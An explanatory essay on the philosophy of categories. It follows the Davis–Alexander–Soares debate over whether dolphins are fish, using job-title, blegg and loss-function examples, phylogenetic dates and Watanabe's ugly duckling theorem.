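Bob's defence has some force. The roster entry does predict what is printed on the business card, so on those two features the vice presidents form a perfect cluster. Davis answers that Bob has chosen a thin subspace, meaning he compares jobs on very few features and leaves out the ones that matter to everybody else. In a thicker subspace that also includes pay, authority and complexity, the vice presidents split into two groups that share only their title. Davis proposes adding this mistake to Yudkowsky's list of 37 ways words can be wrong.

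The sailors' category also leaves out a lot, including lungs, milk and ancestry. But a sailor who learns that an unfamiliar animal belongs to the category can predict its shape, its fins and where to look for it. Knowing that a man is a vice president of Bob's kind only lets someone predict where else the words "Vice President" will appear.

But counting shared features isn't quite the right test. Bob could add an email signature, a name plate and a parking sign, and the vice presidents would match on five features instead of two. All five would result from a single decision in Bob's office, and the sorter's wage would still be $9.50. Davis acknowledged a similar difficulty in the comments under *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, his 2021 sequel. A reader pointed out that features do not come ready-made, and that working out which ones to use is most of the problem. Davis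 replied that asking for a cluster in a thick subspace probably works, but that "there has to be some deeper principle" to explain why so many features agree. The job example doesn't depend on finding that principle, because applicants plainly want to know about pay.

Elsewhere in those comments, Davis gives another reason for distrusting thin categories. If being a vice president implied nothing about pay, power or duties, he says, it is hard to see why anyone would want to be one, unless they were confusing it with what the title used to mean. This seems right about the sorter, who was delighted until he asked about his salary. It is less clear for people who enjoy a title because it impresses their relatives, though their enjoyment still depends on the relatives not knowing of cases like Bob's.

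### Why Davis rejects the comparison with borders

If a category is a predictive model, changing its boundary is quite different from moving a border on a map. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* explains the difference with another factory example, in which an engineer programs machines to sort two kinds of objects. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped objects that contain vanadium, a valuable metal, while "rubes" are red cubes that contain none. A sensor scores each object's blueness and egg shape on separate eight-point scales, and a more expensive scanner detects whether the object contains vanadium.

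The engineer could store the probability of every combination in a table with 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. But the features are conditionally independent given the kind of object, so a model with three categories (blegg, rube and other) gives the same probabilities with only 57 numbers. Three are the shares of objects in each category (48% bleggs, 48% rubes and 4% other), and the other 54 are how often the members of each category have each score and contain or lack vanadium.

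Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows an object with an egg-shape score of 7. The model gives a 96% probability that the object is a blegg, and from this a 97.5% probability that its blueness score is 5 or more. The engineer has used the category to infer colour from shape.

The sorting machine can then send its conclusion, as the single word "blegg", to a machine that drills for vanadium. The drill doesn't need the photograph, because it has its own model of what bleggs are like. This works only while the two machines use the word for the same cluster. If the engineer extends "blegg" to an object that scores 1 for blueness and 2 for egg shape, the drill will wear out on a rube.

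Davis argues that none of this happens when a country acquires land. The United States' purchase of Alaska changed which government gave orders to the police and soldiers there, but it did not alter anyone's predictive model. Nobody uses a place's latitude to guess its country and then uses the country to guess its longitude. Davis admits that one could write a program to do this, but he cannot think why anyone would want to. "Countries aren't Bayesian networks", he writes, meaning that they are not systems of linked probabilities for inferring one feature from another.

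Longitude is an unfair feature to judge countries by, because a traveller who learns that a village is in Turkey and not in Syria can predict its currency, the language of its road signs and the uniforms of its police. Countries are therefore useful categories for inference too. They differ from whales in that people can make the features match the boundary. When a village passes from one country to another, the new government brings in its own police and money, and predictions based on the new country soon hold for the village.

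The comparison with borders may therefore suit categories whose members get their features from the way people treat them. Job titles can work like this. Bob changed only the sorter's title, but if he had also provided a large salary and a staff, the sorter would have become a vice president in every sense, just as Alaska became American. One reader of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* complained that Davis dismissed the question of where to draw a nation's border as a mere metaphor, although he had opened the essay with it and the question matters in its own right. The complaint is fair, because Davis shows that borders are a poor guide to classifying whales or bleggs but does not show how people should choose a boundary that they will enforce.

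Davis also agrees with Alexander more than his tone suggests. He accepts that an odd boundary is not false, but "only in the sense that no hypothesis is 'false'". Unless a person gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, evidence cannot rule it out completely and can only show that it predicts worse than its rivals. This argument treats a category as if it were a hypothesis. "Dolphins lay eggs" is false whether or not anyone can be completely certain of it, but grouping dolphins with salmon is neither true nor false until someone uses the group to make predictions, which can be false in the ordinary sense.

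### Spoken labels and the categories used in inference

This distinction determines how much of Alexander's position holds. After ten years of studying evolution, his Solomon calls a whale a *dag*, but he predicts that it breathes air and nurses its young from what he knows about whales, not from the broader word. He would lose no points on Davis's score. He is like a speaker who says "Foo" for both groups but remembers which of them have the higher scores.

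Davis accepts that this is possible. He writes that people cannot change the categories their minds use without predicting less well, but they can change the categories they report aloud. He compares this to a man who says he has a dragon in his garage but adds that it is invisible and silent, so that he never expects to find any trace of it. Davis also says that nothing obliges speakers to use "Foo" only for the things near [1, 2, 3]. A word for both clusters could be useful for contrasting them with a third, much more distant cluster, or for people who care only about the first feature and find the difference between 1 and 2 too small to notice.

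So Alexander's position still stands as a claim about words. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, he called the argument over whales "entirely semantic". The Foo example doesn't contradict this, because Solomon and the zoologist agree about every feature.

But Alexander also extends the claim to categories, and his account of planets in the same essay treats a category as a tool for inference. Such a category contains an assumption about how features go together, and that assumption can be mistaken. Alexander says the ideal response to an object like Pluto is to notice that the assumption encoded in the word "planet" does not hold, and to create another group for cases that show the scheme was not as good as people thought. It is hard to see how that differs from finding out that a category was wrong in Davis's sense.

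The Foo example therefore refutes the claim that people can redraw the categories they reason with and lose nothing, but not the claim that they may use one word for two clusters they can tell apart. Much of the heated disagreement comes from people switching between these claims. "I can call dolphins fish" is a claim about words, but it is easily confused with "there is no wrong way to group dolphins," which is about the categories people reason with.

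Word choice still affects inference when a speaker has to inform someone else. Broad categories add little for people who know an animal well, since anyone familiar with dolphins can reason directly from "dolphin". They matter most to someone who has never seen a dolphin, like the person in Davis's example. If "Foo" covers both Foos and Quuxes, a listener who hears only that word will predict 3 and 4.5, no matter how much the speaker knows. If Foos and Quuxes are equally common, the word leaves out exactly 1 bit of information, which the speaker can supply with an adjective.

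This makes agreement between speakers important. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis describes a dictionary definition as a pointer that lets different people pick out the same category in their own minds. A definition works best if it names a clear-cut feature that everyone can check, even though most of a word's everyday usefulness comes from fuzzier features that tend to occur alongside the clear-cut one.

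One reader of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* asked what harm a speaker does by announcing an unusual boundary in advance. A listener who knows that "blegg" now includes a few rubes will allow for them and end up with correct, though less informative, probabilities. Another reader observed that such announcements vary in how much they help. A listener told that "book" also covers vegan chocolate bars has two possibilities to consider when they receive a "book", but a listener told that it also covers a small number of random other things has hardly any idea what might arrive. Both comments suggest that the loss depends on what listeners know about the new boundary as well as on its shape. Davis replied that a listener can make the same allowance for a speaker who lies at a known rate, which makes this a question about deception.

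Another reader offered a case in which using one word for different things seems to do no harm. Imagine a "neural fireplace", a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a realistic fire. If most people like it about as much as a wood-burning or electric fireplace, they may tell their architects to "include a fireplace" and leave them to install whichever is cheapest. Clients could then say what they want in a single word, even though it covers very different machines. Davis answered that all three devices form a cluster for people who care only about the experience, but only the wood-burning and electric fires do for people who also care about light and warmth. He wanted anyone who favours the broader word to argue that the experience is what matters.

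The reader replied that even a boundary chosen for this reason makes the word less informative, because people who hear "fireplace" can no longer expect real light. Davis's standard allows for that loss. A client who wants only the look of a fire loses nothing from the broader word, but one who needs the fireplace to heat the house in a power cut will have to ask which kind the architect means.

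## Which similarities should decide whether a whale is a fish

Habitat and descent both pick out real clusters of animals, and English could have a word for each, but people disagree about which cluster should get the short, familiar word "fish". In his June 2021 Twitter thread, Soares argued that the word should go to the animals that swim.

In the thread quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares considers two ways to define "fish". The first counts every descendant of the most recent common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish. Land animals descend from that ancestor too, so frogs, birds, humans and dolphins would all be fish. Soares thinks this is absurd and concludes that the word should follow large, visible features that matter to people. Defined that way, he says, it naturally covers "all the swimmy creatures", including dolphins, and he sides with a child who points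 at a whale and says "look, a fish". He suspects that the word used to have this meaning, and that people forgot it once pedants learned about genealogy and began correcting them.

Soares leaves out the usual dictionary definition of a fish, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, which excludes dolphins without mentioning ancestry. Wiktionary, as Davis quotes it, lists this sense first and Soares's broad one second, labelled "archaic or loosely". Davis would have been happy for people to use the second sense more often, but he objected to Soares's wish for it to replace the first. Soares had offered technical names such as Gnathostomata, the jawed vertebrates, to anyone who still cared about ancestry. These are poor substitutes for "fish", because dolphins and humans are also jawed vertebrates.

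Soares gave up much of this when Davis challenged him. He said he was not entrenched on either side about "fish", and that the part of his argument he still endorsed was a warning that people who offer to refine your concepts sometimes mean to steal them. He also withdrew the word "staggering" as a description of how hard the ordinary category is to grasp, explaining that he was staggered by how rarely people notice that they learned it as children. He still finds the category awkward because it groups lungfish with lampreys and leaves out sea turtles, which doesn't help him when he watches an ocean documentary.

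Soares did not think he had reversed Yudkowsky's 2008 verdict. He took Yudkowsky's example to be about someone who wants "fish" to predict things like breathing and bone structure, and he agreed that such a person should not count dolphins as fish. This leaves a narrower disagreement about what ordinary speakers use the word for. But Soares also listed ten things that had changed his mind, and several are complaints about classifying animals by descent at all.

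### What descent predicts

Davis answered these complaints in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. He starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. An animal's genome is at the root of this graph, upstream of its skeleton, organs and much of its behaviour. Parents pass their genomes to offspring with only a few changes, so close relatives have similar genomes and tend to be similar in general. This is also why knowing an animal's kind can make its features conditionally independent.

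A group based on descent can therefore predict traits that nobody used to form it. Anatomists say that the human skeleton has 206 bones, although no one has counted most people's bones. Similarly, someone who classes dolphins as mammals because they produce milk can correctly guess that they have three small bones in the middle ear. Davis adds that people who first noticed dolphins for their fins and swimming could later discover that dolphins are warm-blooded, have eyelids, and sleep with half of the brain at a time.

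Davis thinks "finned swimming animal" predicts much less. Someone told that an unfamiliar animal belongs to this group can infer from the definition that it has fins and swims, but not whether it has gills or lungs, or whether it lays eggs. He accepts that a short phrase such as "sea creatures" is useful when only the shared features of swimming animals matter. His title means that animals related by blood resemble each other in more respects than animals that merely share the water.

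A reader, TekhneMakre, replied in the comments that a shared way of life also makes animals similar. Dolphins and fish both swim by undulating because of how water swirls around a moving body, which their ancestry does not explain. But dolphins also breathe air, and their way of life does not explain that. Another reader added that genes and habitat affect each other.

This is a fair correction to Davis's diagram. The genome is at the root of the graph for a single animal's life, but over millions of years the sea determined which genomes survived. Habitat can therefore predict unseen traits too. Many animals of the open sea, including dolphins, sharks and penguins, have dark backs and pale bellies, although this coloring isn't part of the definition of a sea creature. But habitat seems to predict fewer things than descent does. A reader called tailcalled hoped to show that dolphins are ecologically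 similar to fish, but gave up the idea. Dolphins are large, intelligent and social, and they care for their young for a long time. According to tailcalled, no fish species combines these traits, so dolphins resemble mammals even in how they live.

English also has common words for traits that evolved many times. One commenter's example was "carnivore", which covers any animal that eats meat, whatever its ancestry. Davis agreed that it would be crazy to abolish such words. He claimed only that words tied to ancestry are useful in more situations. If someone asks what kind of pet you have, you say "a cat" and not "a carnivore", although both are true, because the listener can also infer whiskers, fur and meowing from "cat".

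Davis concedes that someone who only wants to watch a documentary may gain nothing from the deeper structure, but he thinks they still benefit from a language that vets and zoologists can use. He compares them to an injured runner who may know only that an ankle hurts. A sprain and a stress fracture need different recoveries, so it would be a mistake to call both a "hurtankle" and ignore the difference. Similarly, doctors distinguish bacterial from viral infections that cause the same symptoms, because antibiotics cure only the bacterial ones.

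A reader answered that causes matter only when they change the treatment. Doctors set a broken bone the same way whether the patient fell out of a tree or was hit by a falling rock. Another doubted that anyone but specialists would ever use what "mammal" implies about dolphins, and thought schools had more important things to teach. Davis replied that it is hard to predict which knowledge will be useful. That is a good reason to teach children that dolphins breathe air and nurse their young, but they could learn this without the narrow sense of "fish", as Dupré's phrase "mammalian fish" suggests.

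### Fish, monkeys and reptiles

Soares also complained, as Taylor does, that fish are not a clade. Biologists distinguish three kinds of groups according to how their members are placed on the family tree:

| Kind of group | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monophyletic (a clade) | An ancestor and all of its descendants | Mammals; birds |
| Paraphyletic | An ancestor and its descendants, except for one or more branches | Fish, without land vertebrates; monkeys, without apes; reptiles, without birds |
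| Polyphyletic | Animals from separate branches, without the animals that connect them | Flying animals; fish and dolphins together |

Soares wrote that paraphyletic groups seemed to "lack the courage of their convictions". Whales descend from hoofed land mammals, which descend from lobe-finned fish, the branch that includes lungfish and coelacanths. He thought it inconsistent to count whales as even-toed ungulates, the group that contains cows and pigs, but not as lobe-finned fish.

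Davis denies that people first decided to define animals by descent and then made an exception for fish. The complaint would be fair if they had. People look for groups of animals that resemble one another, and end up talking about descent because it is the main reason for the resemblance. Leaving out a branch makes sense when its members have changed a lot. The vertebrates that moved onto land evolved many new features there, so it is reasonable to want a word for their relatives that stayed in the water. Another reader of the exchange pointed out that this depends on the date. "Reptile", without birds, is a useful category today, but would have been much less useful in the Jurassic, when birds had only begun to differ from their relatives.

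Davis asks that a good category usually be connected on the family tree. If you trace the line from a salmon through its common ancestor with a shark to the shark, every animal along the way is a fish. The line from a salmon to a dolphin passes through four-legged land animals. Adding dolphins to the fish while leaving out these ancestors would make the category polyphyletic, which is worse than paraphyletic by the standard of descent. So someone who rejects the ordinary category for being paraphyletic cannot consistently prefer Soares's. Soares could reply that his category was never supposed to follow descent. That reply works, but then he can't argue that people would accept his category if they followed their own convictions.

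### Sharks are more distant relatives than dolphins

Vaniver, a reader of *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, argued that taking dolphins off the list of fish is bad phylogenetics, the study of how living things are related. Yudkowsky's list was salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, and Vaniver looked up when the ancestors of each animal separated from those of guppies. Salmon and trout separated about 206 million years ago, dolphins about 435 million and sharks about 473 million, so if distant relatives have to be removed from the list, sharks should be removed before dolphins.

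His figures came from TimeTree, a database of published estimates that biologists make by comparing molecular sequences. According to Kumar, Suleski and colleagues (2022) in *TimeTree 5*, the database reports the median when several studies have dated the same split, but the vast majority of splits have been dated by only one study. *The Evolution of Tau Phosphorylation and Interactions*, a paper on a brain protein, takes the same two older dates from TimeTree. It dates the split between mammals and ray-finned fishes, which include guppies, to 435 million years ago, and the split between mammals and cartilaginous fishes, which include sharks, to 473 million years ago. For the youngest date, *Genome Sequencing Provides Novel Insights into Mudflat Burrowing Adaptations in Eel Goby* gives TimeTree's range of 165 to 264 million years for the split between rainbow trout and turbot, which is the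 same split as that between salmon and guppies. Vaniver's figure falls inside this range.

These papers show that Vaniver read the database correctly, but they don't test the database itself. Other evidence agrees with the database. *Multi-locus phylogenetic analysis reveals the pattern and tempo of bony fish evolution* puts the split between ray-finned fishes and the line that led to mammals at 427 million years ago. According to *Re‐make, re‐model*, a review of vertebrate sense organs, fossils show that the common ancestor of all living jawed vertebrates, including sharks, lived at least 440 million years ago.

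Vaniver's conclusion depends only on the order of the splits, so it would hold even if all the dates were somewhat wrong. Jawed vertebrates have two main branches, and *Zebrafish (Danio rerio) as a Model System* notes that zebrafish and mammals are both on the bony branch, while sharks are on the other. A guppy is therefore more closely related to a dolphin, or to a person, than to a shark. By TimeTree's dates, a coelacanth is also more closely related to a dolphin than to a salmon, because its ancestors separated from those of mammals only 413 million years ago.

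Vaniver is right that nobody can count sharks as fish and exclude dolphins just by counting the years since a common ancestor, but Davis does not use that rule. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, he treats the number of years as evidence of how similar two animals are, and other evidence can outweigh it. Sharks and guppies separated earlier than dolphins and guppies did, but the shark and guppy lines both stayed in the water and kept their gills and fins. The dolphin's ancestors spent a very long time on land, where they lost their gills and became warm-blooded, and they kept these changes when they returned to the sea.

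Davis illustrates the limits of classifying by ancestry with a family tree of life on an alien planet, labelled only with years and the names of species. Someone with only this diagram could not tell which branches had changed enough to deserve their own word. On Earth, people studied the animals first and worked out the tree from what they found.

Even sharks are not a perfectly clear example of fish. One reader said that thinking about whether fish have bones made it harder to see sharks and salmon as the same kind of thing, since a shark's skeleton is made of cartilage. If people grouped sea animals by what their skeletons are made of, they would put dolphins, rather than sharks, with salmon.

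### What people called whales before they knew about evolution

Soares blamed genealogy for separating whales from fish, but Davis replies that the distinction is much older. In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle listed birds, fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as separate large groups of animals. He had no theory of common descent, so Davis concludes that he simply noticed the differences. The later history also fits this conclusion, since Linnaeus classed whales as mammals in 1758, a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

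Aristotle only partly supports the modern view, though. He put cetaceans in a group of their own rather than with cows and horses. He was also a naturalist who studied animals closely, so his classification is poor evidence of what most people called whales.

Davis uses bats to show that ordinary people noticed such differences too. The German word for a bat, *Fledermaus*, means "flutter mouse" and goes back to Old High German, so speakers a thousand years ago apparently thought of a bat as a flying mouse and not as a furry bird. But German also has an old word for a whale, *Walfisch*, which means "whale fish". If names show how people classified animals, German speakers counted whales as fish because of their fins, even though wings had not led them to count bats as birds.

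The evidence from English favours Soares. In the book of Jonah, the King James Bible of 1611 follows the Hebrew and calls the animal "a great fish", but its Gospel of Matthew puts Jonah in "the whale's belly". The translators evidently saw no contradiction in using both words for one animal. Calling a whale a fish was still common at the time of the 1818 trial. Names such as "starfish", "jellyfish" and "shellfish" also fit a time when "fish" covered almost anything that lived in the sea.

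Soares is therefore right about what "fish" used to mean in English, and Davis is right that people could separate whales from fish without knowing anything about evolution. Neither fact determines how people should use the word now.

### Whales that keep getting more like fish

Alexander replied to Davis in the comments under *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* with a thought experiment. Just after the ancestors of whales separated from those of land mammals, the two must have been almost identical, so whales might have resembled land mammals in 99% of ways and fish in 1%. Today, after millions of years in the sea, the figures might be 85% and 15%. After another billion years, they might be 1% and 99%. Alexander asks whether Davis would still insist on classifying whales by descent, when this would tell people almost nothing about them.

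If whales could someday stop being mammals, it seems absurd that they would be obviously mammals one day and obviously fish the next. The alternative is a long period when they resemble both and people may classify them according to what is useful. Alexander asks why Davis thinks we are not in that period already.

Davis answered that he would not insist on descent, because he wants categories that give useful information. He also agreed that no single day would mark the change. He thought people should classify the animals in whatever way best helps them make predictions and decisions in their situation. But he refused to call this classifying them "however you want", because people can be wrong about which category is most useful and may have motives for getting it wrong.

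Said Achmiz, another reader, thought the last question was easy. If whales resemble land mammals in 85% of ways today, as in Alexander's figures, "mammal" is still clearly the better category for guessing traits not yet observed. Someone who classes whales as mammals will guess right about 5.7 times (85/15) as often as someone who classes them as fish.

The same calculation explains why nothing sudden has to happen later. Suppose people make 100 guesses about traits on which fish and land mammals differ:

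- At 85% to 15%, someone who guesses from "fish" makes 70 more mistakes than someone who guesses from "mammal".
- At 60% to 40%, the difference is 20 mistakes.
- At 50% to 50%, there is no difference, and after that "fish" gives the better guesses.

A wrong choice would harm people's predictions less as whales approached the halfway point between mammals and fish. Near that point it would hardly matter, so people would be free to choose either category. The choice would begin to matter again as whales became more like fish.

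Achmiz's answer assumes that people are equally likely to ask about any of the traits. A sailor who only wants to know an animal's shape, its fins and where to find it may be asking entirely about the 15%, so "fish" would be the better guess for the sailor even today. Davis allows for this, since he accepts that a dolphin belongs to both clusters. But he thinks people will more often use a word for things that share many features than a word for things that share few, because they don't always know beforehand which features will be relevant.

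### How anyone could count traits

Alexander made up his percentages for the sake of argument, and it is hard to see how a biologist could replace them with measurements. Warm blood could count as one trait, or as hundreds if each chemical reaction that keeps a body warm counted separately. Fins, a tail and a smooth outline could count as three similarities between a dolphin and a salmon, or as one, since all of them help an animal move through water. Anyone could get the result they wanted by dividing some traits more finely than others.

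Letters of DNA are easier to count, but counting them would favour descent. Different genes can build similar bodies, so Alexander's future whales might look and behave almost exactly like fish while their DNA still resembled that of cows. By this count they would never reach 99%. His thought experiment makes sense only if the "ways" are features of bodies and behaviour, the kind people notice.

Davis accepts that features do not come ready-made. He thinks conditional independence gives a deeper explanation than clusters do, because it lets people construct a space with clusters in it. But he admits that this explanation is also incomplete, because it does not explain where the variables in a causal graph come from.

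Counting causes instead of traits would not help, because each side would have one. The fins, tail and smooth outline all come from life in the water, while milk, lungs and warm blood all come from the dolphin's mammalian ancestors. Davis's argument that blood is thicker than water depends on ancestry having many more effects than life in the water, which this count would ignore.

A fairer test would start from questions rather than a list of traits. Researchers could ask people who deal with sea animals what they need to know about an unfamiliar one, write down the questions, and then check which category answers more of them. No one would have to decide how many traits an animal has. But the result would depend on whom the researchers asked, because a vet would ask about lungs, blood and milk, and a harbour master about size, speed and where the animal surfaces.

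## How purposes and data together determine the best category

A vet and a harbour master can sort sea animals differently and both do it well, because different mistakes cause them trouble. Statisticians have a standard way of writing down such a problem, which separates what depends on people from what depends on the animals. It has three ingredients:

- a distribution, P(x), which gives the probability of meeting each thing x
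- a loss, L(x, g), which gives the cost of guessing g when the thing is really x
- a number, k, which limits how many categories people may use

A speaker looks at a thing and names its category. A listener hears only the name, and makes whichever guess has the lowest average loss for the things in that category. If g(C) is the best guess for category C, then:

expected loss = Σ P(C) × [average of L(x, g(C)) over the things in C]

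The best division into k categories minimises the sum over all the categories. Purposes determine the loss, which is high for the vet when a guess about lungs is wrong and for the harbour master when a guess about size is wrong. The distribution depends on the world, and neither the vet nor the harbour master can choose it. The limit on k matters because without it people could give each thing its own name and never guess wrong.

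Davis uses squared error as the loss, so an error of 4 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1. The listener's best guess is then the average of the category. For things with several features, the loss is the sum of the squared errors on each feature.

### Two messages that carry one bit each

The simplest example in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* is a random number from 1 to 8, with each number equally likely. Before any message the best guess is 4.5, and the expected squared error is:

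2 × (3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) / 8 = 42 / 8 = 5.25

Suppose the guesser can learn either whether the number is even or odd, or whether it is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8). Each message rules out half the numbers, so each carries one bit.

| Message | Best guess | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Even or odd | 5 if even, 4 if odd | 5 |
| Low or high | 2.5 if low, 6.5 if high | 1.25 |

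Someone who hears "odd" and guesses 4 can be wrong by 3, since the number may be 1 or 7. Someone who hears "low" and guesses 2.5 is never wrong by more than 1.5. Bits measure how much of the uncertainty a message removes, but not how far apart the remaining possibilities are. The calculation for job titles also left out distance, but this didn't matter because pay took only two values.

The low-or-high message is better only for people who care about the size of the number. A gambler who has to bet on whether the number is even, and loses 1 if wrong, has an expected loss of 0.5 before any message. The even-or-odd message reduces this to 0, but the low-or-high message leaves it at 0.5 because each half contains two even and two odd numbers. Davis accepts this, and says that for someone who cares only about parity, 2 is more like 12,342 than like 3.

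The best division also changes with the data. Suppose the purpose is again to guess the size, but only 1, 4, 5 and 6 come up, all equally often. Dividing them between 4 and 5 gives an expected squared error of 1.25. Putting 1 in a group by itself gives only 0.5, so the dividing line should move to between 1 and 4.

### Gerrymandered bleggs

Davis does the same calculation for the blue, egg-shaped bleggs and red, cubic rubes in his factory. The loss is the squared error on blueness, egg shape and vanadium, with vanadium counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. He compares the natural categories (blegg, rube and other) with a gerrymandered set, in which the boundary around the bleggs has a thin tail that winds across the diagram to include some rubes.

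| What the listener knows | Error on all three features | Error when colour is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.63 | 6.94 |
| Compact category | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Gerrymandered category | 4.12 | 1.81 |

Davis's code for these figures, posted as zackmdavis under the title *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"*, shows where the error comes from. Bleggs and rubes each have an expected squared error of 1 around their own average. Together they make up 96% of the objects and contribute 0.96 to the total error. The other 4% are random objects, which vary much more and contribute 0.42, for a total of 1.38.

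The gerrymandered boundary puts three sixteenths of the rubes in with the bleggs. These rubes are far from the typical blegg, and they pull the category's average away from the real bleggs, so the listener's guesses get worse for both. This category accounts for about 3.55 of the 4.12. But the two sets of labels are almost equally good when measured in bits. Calculated from the distribution in the code, the compact labels carry about 1.16 bits about an object's features, and the gerrymandered labels carry about 1.11.

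A buyer who doesn't care about colour has a different loss, and all the figures in the last column are lower because there is less to get wrong. But the compact categories still remove about 90% of the error, while the gerrymandered ones remove about 74%. This change of purpose affects the size of the errors but not which categories are better.

The example shows that a boundary like this has serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that anyone in the dispute over whales has drawn one. Davis designed the tail, and it follows no similarity that a worker in the factory would notice. He later gives a motive for it, the supplier's revenue. Solomon's category of sea creatures follows fins and habitat, which occur together. To compare "fish" with and without whales, we need a case where both groupings are compact on some of the features.

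### When a purpose moves the line

Davis gave such a case when he answered Alexander in the comments under *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. He describes three things by ten features each:

- u = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- v = (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2)
- w = (3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The first three features of u match those of v, and the last seven match those of w. In this example, u is like a dolphin, v like a salmon and w like a horse. Davis says a rich language will probably have a word for each pair, though people will probably use the word for u and w more often.

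If people have only two words for the three things, they have to choose which two will share a word. If every feature counts equally, u belongs with w, because the squared distance between them is 3 × 2² = 12, while the squared distance between u and v is 7 × 2² = 28.

Suppose a sailor cares more about the first three features, say shape, fins and habitat, and multiplies the squared errors on them by a weight m. The distance between u and w becomes 12m, while the distance between u and v is still 28. These are equal when m = 28/12 = 7/3, so u belongs with v if each of the first three features matters more than 7/3 times as much as each of the others. When m = 3, the distances are 36 and 28, and the sailor should group the dolphin with the salmon, even though the sailor and the vet agree on every number in the three lists.

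This part of Alexander's position is substantial, but it is all that the mathematics can support. No weight puts v and w together, because the distance between them, 12m + 28, is greater than either of the other distances whenever both sets of features matter at all. People can have very different interests in these ten features, and still none of them would have a reason to group the salmon with the horse and leave the dolphin out.

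Someone could still get that result by adding a feature. Both v and w contain a number greater than 1, and u does not. A person who cared only about this would group v with w and make no mistakes. Some everyday categories depend on features that are just as hard to find in a list of basic properties, so the example is less contrived than it sounds.

### Poison and large grey ears

Davis uses poison as an example. Cyanide and hemlock have little in common chemically, and a mind that studied chemicals but had never met a human would have no reason to group them. People group them because both can kill. Poisons form a compact cluster in a space whose dimensions are effects on human health, but they are scattered across a space of chemical properties, where the same category would need a complicated boundary.

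Which substances count as poisons depends on whose health is at stake. Theobromine, a substance in chocolate, is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so a vet and a doctor need different lists of poisons. But once they have decided which patients they care about, their patients' biochemistry determines which substances belong on each list. A manufacturer can't make its pill safer by threatening to sue anyone who calls it a poison.

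People's values can also enter the loss by making some mistakes count as worse than others. A forager who takes a deadly mushroom for an edible one may die, while one who makes the opposite mistake misses a meal. Suppose death is 10,000 times as bad as a missed meal. The forager should class a mushroom as poisonous if the chance that it is deadly is above 1 in 10,001. For a starving forager, a missed meal is much worse, and if death is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 11. A mushroom with a 1 in 100 chance of being deadly would move from "poison" to "food", even though its chemistry and the evidence about it are the same.

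The stakes of a wrong guess help to determine the best category, as the forager example shows. When Davis writes that the mathematical structure behind language "makes no reference to the stakes", he means the good that a label might do, such as saving farm animals if people called meat substitutes "meat". His remark should be limited to stakes of that kind.

A purpose can also justify a category that looks absurd. Alexander invented the word "eargreyish", meaning grey with large ears, to mock the kind of argument in which mice must be larger than grizzly bears because they are eargreyish, like elephants, and elephants are enormous. Davis regards this as a typical misuse of a thin subspace. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked Davis to imagine that a new predator has reached a region. A biologist suspects that it has trouble seeing grey and that large ears help animals hear it coming,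 so that only animals with both traits will escape extinction. The word "eargreyish" would save the biologist a lot of repetition when discussing these animals in grant applications and field reports.

Davis agreed that this use was fine, since the fault in Alexander's example was the inference about size. He added the example of a photographer who wants pictures of snakes with red and yellow stripes. The photographer can put the harmless scarlet kingsnake and the venomous coral snake in one category, but anyone who has to handle the snakes needs two. Davis said he had no rigorous account of what makes a feature relevant in a given context.

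The loss partly explains which features are relevant. A feature is relevant if a wrong guess about it increases the loss, or if it helps us predict another feature for which a wrong guess would. The biologist's category could fail this test. If the predator hunts by smell, grey animals with large ears will die as often as the rest, and the category won't help the biologist predict what they wanted to know.

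### Where the features come from

A loss measures how bad each error about a feature is, so it requires a list of features. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that shows how much similarity depends on that list. He called it the ugly duckling theorem because it seems to imply that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The theorem is easy to check with three animals, a salmon, a dolphin and a cow. There are eight possible groups of them, counting the empty group and the group of all three. The salmon and the dolphin are together in two of these, the group of just those two and the group of all three. Each of the other pairs is also together in two groups. If every possible group counts as a property its members share, every pair of animals has the same number of properties in common. By the philosopher Nelson Goodman's general formula, any two of n things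 share 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call it hopeless to classify living things by overall similarity. They say that if any characteristic can count, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar to one another.

Blumson rejects the conclusion and traces it to the assumption that similarity depends on the number of shared properties. In his view, some properties count for more than others and should be weighted by their "naturalness or importance". The argument does not depend on infinity, since it works with three animals. He also thinks that many theories which deny that every predicate picks out a real property don't help. On David Armstrong's influential theory, he argues, each thing would have at most one property, and everything would resemble everything else to degree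 zero.

Most of the dispute about whales is about how importance, which depends on what people want, relates to naturalness, which is supposed to depend on the world. The psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues observed that a zebra would be more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if stripes had enough weight in the comparison. Alexander's side can say that people choose the weights, while Davis's side would like the world to determine at least some of them.

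Davis did not dispute Watanabe's theorem when a reader asked him about it. He suspected that the full answer had something to do with living in an orderly universe, where some ways of learning work better than others, but said he didn't understand this well enough to explain it. He claimed only that the data determine the categories once someone's values have selected the features. On this view, Watanabe's result applies to someone with no purpose, who cares as much about whether an animal belongs to {salmon, cow} as about whether it breathes water. Nobody is in that position, so people can still choose the best categories for a given loss, but the theorem shows that they can't find the best categories by counting similarities with no loss in mind.

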